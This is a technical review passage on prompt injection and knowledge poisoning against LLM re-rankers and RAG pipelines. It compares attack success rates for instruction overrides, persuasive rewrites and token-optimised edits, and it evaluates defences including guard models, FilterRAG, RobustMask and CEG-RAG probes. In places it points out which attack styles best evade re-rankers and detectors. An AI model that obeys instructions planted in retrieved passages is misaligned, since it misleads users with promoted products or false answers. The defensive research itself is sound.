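*Can It Reach the Generator?* is the most detailed test of what happens to injected instructions in a full pipeline. It uses Amazon product-search data, and the attacker edits one product's description to try to get the assistant to recommend it.

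The retriever was either BM25 or a dense model, with 200 queries for each. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ranked the ten best products in the listwise format. The generator, also Qwen3-8B, then received the top five and had to recommend three. An attack succeeded if the target product was among those three.

The seven attacks fall into three groups:

- One is a fixed instruction override, which adds the same text to every product and requires no access to the system.
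- Three use a language model to write and improve persuasive text. They are called CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP.
- Three (SRP, RAF and STS) use a model's parameters to search for tokens that promote the product. The researchers ran this search on Qwen3-8B itself, which should have favoured the attacker.

#### Retrieval held fixed

The first experiment excluded the edit's effect on retrieval by always placing the attacked product last among the ten retrieved. The researchers compared results with and without the re-ranker. When all ten products still went to the generator, re-ranking raised the attack success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only the top five reduced that increase by 4.6 points.

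The generator had the same ten products before and after the 16.5-point rise, so the rise came only from the change in their order. Qwen3-8B tended to recommend products that appeared early in its prompt, and the re-ranker moved the attacked product forward. If the system had passed on only the retriever's top five, the attacked product would not have reached the generator.

The average also hides a large difference between attacks. Re-ranking added 25.5 points to the override and the three persuasive attacks, but only 4.5 to the token-optimised ones. Even those 4.5 points may be mostly unrelated to the attack, because a product in last place can't fall, so re-ranking would raise it on average even without an attack.

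A later test gives a better idea of this because it used products that the re-ranker itself had ranked last before the attack. The token-optimised edits barely moved them, to an average rank between 9.2 and 9.4. The other four attacks moved them to between 3.5 and 4.6, so the re-ranker was responding to those attacks.

The cutoff mattered most for TAP, whose success rate fell by 17 points when only five products went through. TAP often lifted the product off the bottom but not into the top five. With the cutoff, TAP did 5.8 points worse than it did without any re-ranker. The override lost only half a point, because it usually put the product well inside the top five.

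#### The full pipeline

In the full test, the researchers put each edited description back into the collection and ran the search again. The table shows the results, averaged over the two retrievers, for products that the re-ranker had placed tenth before the attack. In the "generator alone" column, the generator received all ten products directly, with the attacked one listed last.

| Attack | Recommended by generator alone | Still retrieved | In the top five after re-ranking | Recommended by full pipeline |
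|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override | 11.0% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| STS | 1.0% | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The token-optimised attacks lost about a quarter of their products at retrieval, since the added tokens changed both the wording and the vector. The re-ranker then placed nearly all the rest below the cutoff. But these attacks had already failed when the generator got the products directly, so the pipeline accounts for little of the collapse that *Can It Reach the Generator?* describes.

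The fixed override lost the most at retrieval. Its text doesn't mention the product, so it dilutes the description, and about four in ten edited products dropped out of the pool. Even among the edited products that were still retrieved, only about a third reached the top five, compared with 69% of targets when retrieval was held fixed.

Position in the prompt may be part of the reason. The re-ranker favoured attacked products that came late in its list, while the generator favoured early ones. Moving an override from sixth to tenth place raised its chance of a top-three rank by about 35 points. The fixed test always put the product tenth, which helped the attacker, but in the full pipeline its position depended on the retriever.

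The two CORE attacks stayed on the customer's topic, so the retriever returned over 90% of their products. The re-ranker then put most of those in the top five. CORE-reason did slightly better with real retrieval (53.5%) than with retrieval held fixed (49.5%), because its text overlaps heavily with the query, which led the retriever to rank it higher.

Both CORE attacks succeeded far more often in the full pipeline than with the generator alone. The success rates with the generator alone were low partly because the product was last in a list of ten, but they were still only about 40% when it was sixth.

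The strongest evidence for the re-ranker as a defence comes from TAP. The generator recommended TAP's product about 94% of the time when it was in the final five, but the re-ranker kept roughly half of the retrieved products out of that set, and the attack's success rate fell from 77.5% to 40.3%.

The paper's main claim, that earlier tests overstated the danger by holding retrieval fixed, also depends on the starting position. Running the search again cut average success from 30% to 23% for products that began tenth, but left it at about 33% for products that began sixth, just below the cutoff. CORE-reason succeeded with 69.5% of the products that began sixth. An attacker whose product nearly makes the top five therefore has a much easier task, and real retrieval does little to stop the attack.

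The re-ranker did improve results when nobody was attacking. Listwise ranking raised nDCG for the top five passages from 0.61 to 0.68 with BM25 and from 0.68 to 0.72 with the dense retriever. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the highest places.

### Which models and formats are most vulnerable

The same four researchers had already tested inserted instructions on a wider range of re-rankers in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which repeated and extended the 2025 experiments. They gave each model passages in pairs or groups of four, inserted an instruction into a passage the model had not chosen as most relevant, and checked whether that passage now came first. They ran 4,096 trials for each combination of model, format and attack.

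One of their attacks replaces the ranking task with a different task, while the other keeps the task but changes what counts as relevant. The table gives success rates for the second attack on web-search queries from 2019, with the instruction at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
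| Qwen3-14B | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3.0% | 5.3% | No valid output |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, but Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest in its family, was an exception. In the pairwise format, attacks on it succeeded 75% of the time, far more often than attacks on the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter versions.

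No ranking format was safe either. The attack that replaces the task worked on the two small Qwen3 models more than 95% of the time in pairwise ranking, even though that format looks good for them in the table. For all the models in the table except Flan-T5-XL, the same attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of pairwise trials and 73% to 100% of setwise trials. Listwise ranking was less vulnerable overall, mainly because the smaller models resisted attacks in that format.

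Flan-T5 was the clear exception. Averaged over both attacks and both positions in the passage, the attacks' success rate was 3.2% against the 0.8-billion-parameter version and 3.3% against the 3-billion one. These averages leave out listwise ranking, where Flan-T5 could not produce a usable list. While the other models process text from left to right, Flan-T5 has a separate encoder that processes the whole prompt in both directions. Yin and colleagues think this keeps an instruction near the end from getting too much weight.

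Another possibility is that Flan-T5 is worse at following unfamiliar instructions, as its trouble with the listwise format suggests. Either way, it can still rank passages, and its larger version scored 0.695 on nDCG for the top ten, compared with 0.718 for Qwen3-8B and 0.506 for BM25 alone. Gemma-3-1B also looked fairly resistant, with an average attack success rate of 8.3%, but its nDCG was only 0.233, so it was of no use as a re-ranker.

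Yin and colleagues then measured the damage to a complete ranking. They used the setwise format, which they had found the most vulnerable, and inserted instructions into every irrelevant passage among 100 candidates. Average nDCG fell from 0.658 to 0.295. For most models, the attacked ranking was worse than the initial BM25 order, but Flan-T5's scores hardly changed.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a severe test. The attacker has to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, which is unlikely in practice. The experiment shows how badly a re-ranker can fail, but it doesn't measure how often a single planted passage would get through.

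*Can It Reach the Generator?* describes Qwen3-8B as highly vulnerable. But in the replication's listwise tests, this kind of instruction worked on Qwen3-8B 38% of the time, compared with at least 97% for Qwen3-14B and every larger model in the table. A larger re-ranker might therefore have let more of the fixed overrides through in the shopping tests, although it could not have recovered those already lost at retrieval.

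### From promoted products to false answers

*Can It Reach the Generator?* used one model for both ranking and writing, so text tuned to that model could work at both stages. A system with two unrelated models might be harder to attack. The models in both papers are well behind current ones, and newer training may have changed how readily models follow instructions in passages.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Qwen3-8B. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a description on four other LLM re-rankers, using lists of up to ten items. The order of the methods was similar on all four. Token-optimised text was the weakest, raising an item by at most 0.3 places in a list of ten on the main model. The best plain rewrites, made without access to the re-ranker, raised it by 0.7 to 1.1 places. TAP, which could query the re-ranker, raised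 it the most.

Nimase and colleagues link the weakness of the optimised tokens to the ranking prompt, because the attackers had the model's parameters but not the prompt's exact wording. Persuasive prose seems more likely than a tuned string to remain effective when that wording changes. The test had no retrieval stage, so it supports only the re-ranking results.

The limitation to product data seems less serious for fixed overrides. Yin and colleagues also tested medical, scientific, encyclopaedic and argumentative collections, and models that were vulnerable on web search were also vulnerable on these (correlation 0.97). The overrides succeeded most often in the collection with the shortest documents, about 50 words on average, probably because the instruction made up more of each document.

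The results are harder to apply to false answers. The shopping assistant had to recommend three of the five products it received, so a random choice would have included the attacked one 60% of the time. In the warranty case, the false claim may have to be chosen over the manual's, so reaching the top five is a smaller part of the attacker's job.

Many of the attacked products matched the query poorly and needed help to rise, but a planted page with a false warranty period already matches the question and doesn't need an instruction to the re-ranker. Adding one could keep the page out of the pool or expose it to a detector like the one that *Can It Reach the Generator?* fine-tuned on its own attacks. Even resistance to injected instructions as strong as Flan-T5's would not help against such a page. None of these experiments tested whether an LLM re-ranker would rank the real manual above it.

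## Can a scorer be trained to recognise planted text?

A relevance scorer ranks passages by how well they answer the question, so a false warranty page that answers it well can rank highly. A detector might demote that page, because researchers train it on clean and planted passages to estimate the probability that a passage is planted.

Trained detectors have done very well against the attacks they were trained on, but much worse in the few tests on other kinds of planted text. Fluent false rewrites of genuine passages are hard to detect, even for a detector trained on them.

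### From suspicion to rank

Let $f(q,p)$ be the re-ranker's relevance score, as before, and let $g(q,p)$ be the detector's suspicion score, between 0 and 1. A system can remove every passage whose suspicion reaches a threshold $\tau$ and fill the context from the rest:

$$\mathrm{context}(q) = \mathrm{Top}_k \text{ by } f \text{ of } \{p \in \mathrm{pool}(q) : g(q,p) < \tau\}$$

Or it can keep every passage in the running and subtract a penalty, whose size depends on $\lambda$:

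$$f'(q,p) = f(q,p) - \lambda\, g(q,p)$$

Suppose the genuine manual page has a relevance of 0.9 and the detector wrongly gives it a suspicion of 0.6. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the first rule removes the page, however relevant it is. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the second rule lowers its score to 0.6, and the page stays in the context unless five other passages score higher. But the second rule only lowers the score of a planted page with a relevance of 0.95 and a suspicion of 0.9 to 0.5, so that page may stay too, and raising $\lambda$ pushes out both pages.

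The detectors described below all make a yes-or-no decision about each passage, so most of the evidence is about removing passages rather than demoting them. Removing honest passages can help the attacker. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, a filter that compares passages with each other, on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. It prevented the attacker's answer for 20 questions but caused it for 20 others, so the number of questions given the attacker's answer stayed at 60. With five planted passages per question, it prevented the attacker's answer for 65 questions and caused it for one.

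### A guard trained on seven attacks

*Can It Reach the Generator?* tested four detectors on the seven product-search attacks from the previous section. Three were guards, models that companies release to screen text: Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Prompt Guard 2. The researchers made the fourth by fine-tuning Prompt Guard, which has only 86 million parameters, on attacked and clean product descriptions from 104 queries. They kept half of their 345 queries for testing.

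The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacked descriptions that the guard flags). The first four result columns use equal numbers of attacked and clean descriptions. In the last column, about one in ten descriptions was attacked.

| Attack | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard | Fine-tuned guard | Fine-tuned guard, one in ten |
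|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override | 21.0% | 1.5% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 79.2% |
| CORE-review | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 84.4% |
| CORE-reason | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 85.2% |
| TAP | 19.7% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 78.9% |
| SRP | 25.7% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 98.4% | 82.6% |
| RAF | 21.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 76.2% |
| STS | 73.8% | 1.5% | 80.6% | 98.6% | 82.1% |
| Average | 26.3% | 7.0% | 26.2% | 96.9% | 81.2% |

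All three off-the-shelf guards missed most of the attacks. Prompt Guard did well on the two attacks that contain obvious signs of an injected instruction and caught almost nothing else. All three were nearly useless against the two CORE attacks, which had the highest success rates in the full pipeline.

The fine-tuned guard was far better. The paper says that it "detects every attack", but this applies to types of attack, not individual passages. Judging by its F1 scores and false flags, it caught nearly all the fixed overrides, about 94% of the TAP descriptions and about 85% of the RAF ones.

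The test used new queries but the same seven attacks. The fixed override never changes, and each CORE attack follows a template, so the guard could have learned these patterns from the training queries and recognised them in the test queries. A harder test would train on six attacks and test on the seventh, but the paper doesn't include one. Before fine-tuning, Prompt Guard detected one style of attack well but missed almost all attacks of other styles, so the fine-tuned guard may also miss attacks it wasn't trained on.

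### False flags when planted text is rare

The fine-tuned guard's average F1 fell from 96.9% to 81.2% when only about one description in ten was attacked. Some fall was inevitable. If the guard catches a share $d$ of planted passages, has a false positive rate of $r$, and sees $N$ clean passages for each planted one, then

$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{rN}{rN + d}$$

The balanced results for most of the attacks imply a detection rate of about 99% and a false positive rate of about 2.75%. The table shows what happens as planted text gets rarer if these rates don't change.

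| Clean passages per planted one | False flags per planted passage | True flags per planted passage | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 2.7% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 20.0% |
| 99 | 2.72 | 0.99 | 73.3% |
| 1,000 | 27.5 | 0.99 | 96.5% |

The bottom row is plausible because most questions are probably not under attack. If an attacker targets one question in a hundred and gets one passage into its pool of ten, there are 999 clean passages for each planted one.

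The researchers attribute the extra false flags to this imbalance and say that the guard does not flag too much clean text. Their figures only partly support this. At one to nine, a false positive rate of 2.75% would make 20% of flags false, but the measured average was 29.2%, which implies a false positive rate of about 4.4%.

Part of the difference probably comes from the ratio. Retrieval missed some attacked products, which would have left some pools with no planted text. Adjusting for the paper's retrieval figures gives a false positive rate of 3.5% to 3.7% for each of the seven attacks, and this close agreement suggests the adjustment is right. The imbalance therefore explains most of the extra false flags, but the guard also flagged clean text about a third more often than in the balanced test.

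Even a false-positive rate of 3.6% is high for a filter that checks every passage. If its errors are independent, the filter would remove at least one legitimate passage from about 30% of ten-passage pools, even when nobody is attacking.

### Counting the question's words

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wanted a filter that works without access to a model's internal activations, which some other detectors need. Their method, FilterRAG, gives a small language model the question and a single passage and gets an answer. It then measures how much of the passage consists of words from the question and that answer:

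$$\text{Freq-Density}(q,p) = \frac{\sum_{w \,\in\, (q \oplus a)\, \cap\, p} \mathrm{Freq}(w,p)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(p)}$$

Here $a$ is the small model's answer, $q \oplus a$ is the question and answer joined, and $\mathrm{Freq}(w,p)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in passage $p$. Words with similar meanings count as matches. The filter removes any passage that scores 0.2 or more.

The idea is that an attacker has to fit both the question's wording and the false answer into a short text. If a planted warranty page has 30 different words and the matching words occur 9 times, its density is 9/30, or 0.3. If a page of the manual has 80 different words and the matching words occur 8 times, its density is 8/80, or 0.1.

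ML-FilterRAG replaces the fixed threshold with a trained classifier, either a random forest or a similar method called XGBoost. The classifier uses the density, the raw count of matching words, the perplexity, and the probability that the small model assigned to its own answer.

Edemacu and colleagues tested both filters against PoisonedRAG. Each question had four retrieved passages, two planted and two clean, and the generator received at most two of the passages that passed the filter. The table shows the attack success rate and then the share of questions answered correctly, for the black-box attack with GPT-4 as the generator.

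| Dataset | Nothing planted | Planted, no filter | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.0% / 83.3% | 87.0% / 11.9% | 3.0% / 81.8% | 3.0% / 81.0% |
| HotpotQA | 9.0% / 90.8% | 90.0% / 0.0% | 9.0% / 87.0% | 9.1% / 90.5% |
| MS MARCO | 5.0% / 85.1% | 82.4% / 17.3% | 9.0% / 84.0% | 6.0% / 84.9% |

These results are close to those of a system with nothing planted. But half the passages were planted, so false flags mattered far less than they would in normal use. Kumar and Sahaym list this evaluation among those that give no false positive rate.

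FilterRAG's accuracy also depends on the threshold. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, it was 84.0% at a threshold of 0.2, but 62.4% at 0.1, where the filter removed too many clean passages, and 46.2% at 0.4, where it let through too many planted ones. A defender who hadn't seen the attack would have trouble choosing the threshold. Requiring exact word matches raised the planted share of the context from 6.5% to 41.5%, and Edemacu and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit such a rule by using synonyms.

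The classifier's training and test examples all came from the original PoisonedRAG passages and from imitations that GPT-4o wrote, so this is again a test on new examples of a known attack. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other kinds of attack. Even the white-box version of PoisonedRAG reduced ML-FilterRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA from 90.5% to 74.5%, although the attack success rate stayed at 9%.

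This method may also benefit from the target question, which PoisonedRAG's code leaves in its passages. Kumar and Sahaym could not establish whether FilterRAG's test passages contained the question, but they measured how much it can help. On Natural Questions, a rule that only checked whether a passage contained the question caught every planted passage, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. When they removed the question from the planted passages, the rule missed 88% of them.

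Kumar and Sahaym trained their own scorer on planted passages for HotpotQA and MS MARCO, then tested it on Natural Questions, so the collection was new but the style of attack was the same. The scorer missed 1.5% of the planted passages, and 11.8% when they no longer contained the question. It missed 94.8% when the planted passages were genuine passages of ordinary length with only the target fact changed.

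Kumar and Sahaym tested the same kind of scorer on medical text. It caught every planted passage until they made the planted passages as long as the clean ones, and then it missed about 99% of them. The scorer had learned to classify short passages as planted because the short passages in its training data were planted. Removing passage length from its inputs cut the misses to about 3% in one version of this test.

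### False text that reads like the original

Training a scorer on more suitable data didn't work well in the one direct test. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite genuine passages to include invented facts, reversed facts or faulty reasoning, then trained BERT to distinguish the rewrites from the originals. (Their system is different from the RAGuard filter that Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt.)

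On Natural Questions, the detector caught only 22% to 23% of the rewrites, and about 85% of its flags were correct. The test had equal numbers of rewrites and originals, so the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of the originals. With nine originals for each rewrite, about 60% of its flags would be wrong. On a medical collection, it caught nearly half of the rewrites but also flagged about a quarter of the genuine passages.

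The rewrites kept most of the original wording, so the detector had few signs of manipulation to find. Its misses can't be due to an unfamiliar attack, because the training and test rewrites came from the same process.

### Training the ranker itself

Another approach is to train the ranker itself to resist manipulation, without a separate detector. The problem is older than RAG, as website owners have long edited pages to rank higher in search results. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, made what they believed was the first formal study of how small document changes affect a ranking, using data from competitions in which students tried to get their documents ranked highly. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) found that BM25 gave the most stable rankings under this kind of manipulation, ahead of BERT and other neural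 models.

Adversarial training adds attacked or misleading documents to the training data and teaches the model to rank them below good ones. A related method uses plausible but wrong passages as negative examples, and Tran and colleagues list it among current defences for retrievers.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues adversarially trained a dense retriever, using their false rewrites as negative examples. They counted an attack as successful when a rewrite outranked the original and misled the generator. Adversarial training reduced the success rate from 10.1% to 7.2% with 10% of the data poisoned, but raised it at 5%, 20% and 30% poisoning. The numbers of questions were small. Across all four conditions, attacks succeeded in 23 of 431 cases against the ordinary retriever and in 30 against the adversarially trained one.

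The work above concerns first-stage search. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial training on a BERT re-ranker, along with its own method, which hides random words. The attacks changed at most 5% of a document to promote it. The table gives success rates at the top-ten cutoff, so an attack succeeds if it improves the document's rank, whether or not it would change a generated answer.

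| Re-ranker | Keyword stuffing | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained with small changes to word vectors | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Trained on PAT examples | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 60% of words hidden | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% of words hidden | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

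Training on PAT examples barely helped against PAT, but it more than halved PRADA's success rate. Adversarial training therefore also helped against an attack not used in training. Judging from the percentages, each figure comes from only about 40 tests, so the improvement against PAT amounts to a single case. Training with altered word vectors made the Collision attack more successful.

### What a certificate covers

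RobustMask is also meant to give a guarantee, called a certificate, that no edit of a limited size can lift a document into the top $K$. It scores many copies of each document, with different random words hidden in each, and averages the scores. The words an attacker changed are therefore missing from some copies.

Suppose a document has $T$ words, the attacker changes $R$ of them, and each copy shows $k$. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed word is

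$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{T}{k}$$

The attack leaves the other copies unchanged, and scores run from 0 to 1, so the average can't rise by more than $\Delta$. If the passage in place $K$ scores more than $\Delta$ above the next one, no edit of this size can move a lower passage above it.

The average MS MARCO passage has 58 words. If the attacker changes three words, $\Delta$ is 0.28 when each copy shows only six words and 0.98 when each copy shows 41. At 0.98, the guarantee requires an almost impossible lead, so useful certificates depend on hiding most of the text.

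Liu and colleagues report certifying more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the words. But their published condition multiplies $\Delta$ by an estimated average score and by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, which is tiny for a passage of normal length. The second factor doesn't follow from the argument and makes the required lead far too small. For example, in a two-word document with one word visible in each copy, changing one word can raise the average score from 0 to 0.5, but the condition allows for a rise of at most 0.25. The reported rates are therefore not reliable as guarantees, though the error doesn't affect the measured attack results in the table.

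An earlier certified method, CertDR, covered only synonym replacements and required the defender to know the attacker's synonym list. It also harmed ordinary rankings more than RobustMask did. On MS MARCO, CertDR lowered the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage from 0.343 to 0.319, compared with 0.341 for RobustMask with 60% of the words hidden.

Even a correct certificate of this kind would do little against planted passages. It limits how far an edit can raise an existing document, but a passage written from scratch has no earlier version to compare with. If the attacker can change every word, $\Delta$ is 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing. An attacker who can edit the manual's own page, which already ranks first, only needs to change "two" to "five".

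## Can a probe find planted passages in the re-ranker's activations?

A cross-encoder calculates hundreds of intermediate numbers, called activations, about a question and a passage before it reduces them to one relevance score. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations, in this case to estimate whether a passage is planted. The re-ranker calculates the activations anyway, so a probe should add little computing time.

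*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this kind called CEG-RAG. It reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG from what must have been nearly 100% to between 6% and 16%. Even with the defence, the system answered at most half of the attacked questions correctly. It is also unclear whether the probe detects planted text in general or only patterns specific to one attack.

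### What the relevance score leaves out

In a BERT-style cross-encoder, the final layer produces a summary vector $h$ for each pair of question and passage. The relevance score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the function $\sigma$:

$$s = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

Two passages can have the same score but quite different vectors. Suppose $h$ had only two entries and the second entry of $w$ were zero. The manual's page might have the vector (2.0, 0.1) and the planted page (2.0, 1.8). The re-ranker would score them equally, but a probe could tell them apart by the second entry.

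It is hard to know what such an entry would represent in a real model. A cross-encoder has to compare the wording of the question and the passage, so the vector probably contains some information about how closely one repeats the other. It may also reflect the passage's length or style. These are possible signs of manipulation, and relevance training doesn't specifically reward the model for removing them.

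The vector is unlikely to show whether a passage is true, though. Changing "two years" to "five years" in the manual would alter the vector slightly, but a probe can't be trained to identify the correct warranty period from that difference.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) studies a different kind of model, an encoder, and makes the bolder claim that a document's effect on the model's internal state encodes the document's factual stance. It adds each retrieved document to the question in turn and measures how the state shifts. After removing the part due to the topic, it finds that honest documents move the state in a similar direction and planted ones are outliers. One example uses ten documents, two of them planted, retrieved for a question about which group sang "Stairway to Heaven".

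That could be right, but documents that take the same stance, such as naming the same band, may produce similar shifts whether or not they are correct. *RAGSentinel* also assumes that most of the retrieved documents are honest. The encoder is not a re-ranker, so the finding is only indirect evidence about what a re-ranker's activations contain.

### One label for a whole context

CEG-RAG retrieves passages with Contriever, re-ranks them with a cross-encoder, and takes the cross-encoder's final-layer summary vector for each passage. A classifier uses the whole set of vectors to decide whether the context is poisoned. If it is, CEG-RAG identifies the suspect passages and replaces them with lower-ranked ones, so the generator still receives the same number of passages.

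The classifier is trained with multiple-instance learning, which uses labels for groups when the labels of their individual members are unknown. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) gives the example of a medical image that has a single diagnosis but no marks to show which regions are diseased. The group is called a bag, and its members are called instances. In CEG-RAG, the bag is the context and the instances are its passages.

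If $y_k$ is 1 for a planted passage and 0 for a clean one, the label of a bag with $K$ passages is

$$Y = \max(y_1, \ldots, y_K)$$

One planted passage therefore makes the whole bag positive. Training uses the bag label $Y$ but none of the individual passage labels $y_k$.

The classifier can still learn to score individual passages by training on many bags. Suppose an attacked context contains the manual's page, a dealer's page and a planted page. The context's label doesn't show which of the three is planted. But pages like the first two also appear in clean contexts, where the label of 0 trains the classifier to give every passage a low score. Only passages with features that are common in attacked contexts and rare in clean ones can keep a high score.

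The classifier also needs a pooling rule, which combines the passages into one result. The simplest rule scores each passage separately and takes the highest score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on training models to judge reasoning steps, warns that this can make training unstable because all the credit goes to one instance. Averaging the scores avoids that problem, but the classifier can then miss a planted passage among several clean ones.

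Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average whose weights the model learns:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^{\top}\tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{w^{\top}\tanh(V h_j)\}}$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector for passage $k$, $a_k$ is its weight, and $V$ and $w$ are learned during training (this $w$ is separate from the one in the relevance score). A final function $g$ turns the combined vector $z$ into the probability that the bag is positive. This is the general method, and CEG-RAG's pooling layer may differ in its details.

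For example, suppose each vector is a single number, with $V = 1$, $w = 2$ and $g = \sigma$. The values of $h_k$ below are invented.

| Passage | $h_k$ | Weight $a_k$ | Score on its own, $g(h_k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's page | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Dealer's page | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Planted page | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The weighted average is about 2.7, which gives the context a probability of 0.94. A plain average would be 0.5, which would give a probability of 0.62. The planted page stands out both in its weight and in the score it gets when $g$ is applied to it alone.

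The weights can be misleading, though, because they always add up to 1. In a context of five planted pages like the one in the table, each page would have a weight of 0.2, and so would each page in a context of five copies of the manual's page, even though the probabilities for the two contexts would be very different (0.95 and 0.27). A defence that removed passages by weight alone would need another way to handle a context full of planted text.

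Ilse and colleagues describe the weights only as a proxy for scores on individual instances. They also cite earlier work in which multiple-instance methods built to classify bags often disagreed about individual instances. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* adds that the method doesn't force the weights to follow the rule that one positive instance makes a positive bag. A classifier can therefore flag the right contexts but identify the wrong passages within them as planted.

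Researchers in an experiment know which passages they planted, so they could train the probe directly on passage labels. Bag labels, which each cover a whole set of passages, would be more useful to a company whose records show that an answer was wrong but not which passage caused it.

### Detection and repair

Moradi and colleagues tested CEG-RAG on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each dataset had 4,000 questions, and the researchers attacked 2,000 of them with five planted passages per question. CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of the poisoned contexts and located more than 88.4% of the planted passages.

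The abstract calls the false positive rate "very low" but gives no number. Half of the questions in the test were under attack, so false flags made up a smaller share of all flags than they would in normal use. A false flag does less harm here than in a system that refuses to answer, because the generator still gets a full context, but that context may lack the passage with the answer.

After repair, the attack success rates on the three datasets were 11.2%, 6.3% and 16.3%, and the shares of correct answers were 50.0%, 41.1% and 14.0%. If both sets of figures cover the same questions, at least 39%, 53% and 70% of the answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. Some of these may have been refusals, which are usually less harmful than a confident wrong answer but still leave the customer's question about the warranty unanswered.

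Accuracy after the repair should be compared with the same system's accuracy when nobody has planted anything. That baseline can itself be below 50%, as it was on Natural Questions in Nie and colleagues' full pipeline, so low accuracy isn't necessarily due to the repair. A figure of 14.0% is harder to explain by a low baseline.

Replacing the planted passages could leave the generator without the answers to some questions. Suppose the pool holds ten passages and the five planted ones rank highest. A perfect repair would give the generator the passages at ranks 6 to 10 instead. If the manual's page is at rank 8, the generator can then answer the question, but if the retriever never returned that page, the new context won't contain the answer. Questions that require two facts are at greater risk, because the replacements have to supply both.

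Repair can also be incomplete. If CEG-RAG found each planted passage with a probability of 88.4%, and its errors were independent, it would find all five only 54% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because passages written for the same question tend to be similar, so a probe is likely to catch or miss them together. But one remaining passage can be enough to mislead the system. When Dahal and Xiong planted a single passage per question on HotpotQA, a language model judged that the undefended system endorsed the attacker's answer for 35 of 100 questions.

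#### The starting success rate

Moradi and colleagues report that CEG-RAG reduced attack success by an average of 88.74%. The three remaining attack success rates average 11.27%, which is 88.73 percentage points below 100%. This is almost the same as the reported reduction, which suggests that the attack succeeded almost every time without the defence.

One possible reason is that the test included only questions on which the attack had already worked. But a rate this high can also occur without selection, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' test with five planted passages and a cutoff of five. The match therefore doesn't show how the test questions were chosen.

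The difference matters because a defence can also cause the attacker's answer to appear. If the attack succeeds on every test question without the defence, the test can measure only the successes that the defence prevents, not any that it would cause on other questions.

This effect may be smaller than it first seemed. Dahal and Xiong checked by hand the 20 HotpotQA questions on which TrustRAG appeared to introduce the attacker's answer. In 14, the output mentioned that answer but questioned or rejected the planted evidence. TrustRAG actually introduced the answer on only six questions, compared with 16 on which it actually prevented it.

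### What the probe may have learned

The reported CEG-RAG results all concern PoisonedRAG, so they don't show how well the probe would work against other attacks. Using five planted passages per question also makes the test unusually easy. If they fill the context, the classifier only has to distinguish five planted passages from five clean ones. A single planted passage among four clean ones would be a harder test, and is more likely when an attacker has limited access.

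A detector's performance can depend heavily on the number of planted passages in the context. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. It caught 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the attacker's answer when the context had one planted passage, but none when it had five. Their detector uses different signals from CEG-RAG and failed in the opposite situation, but the result shows that a detector that works on one mix of passages may not work on another.

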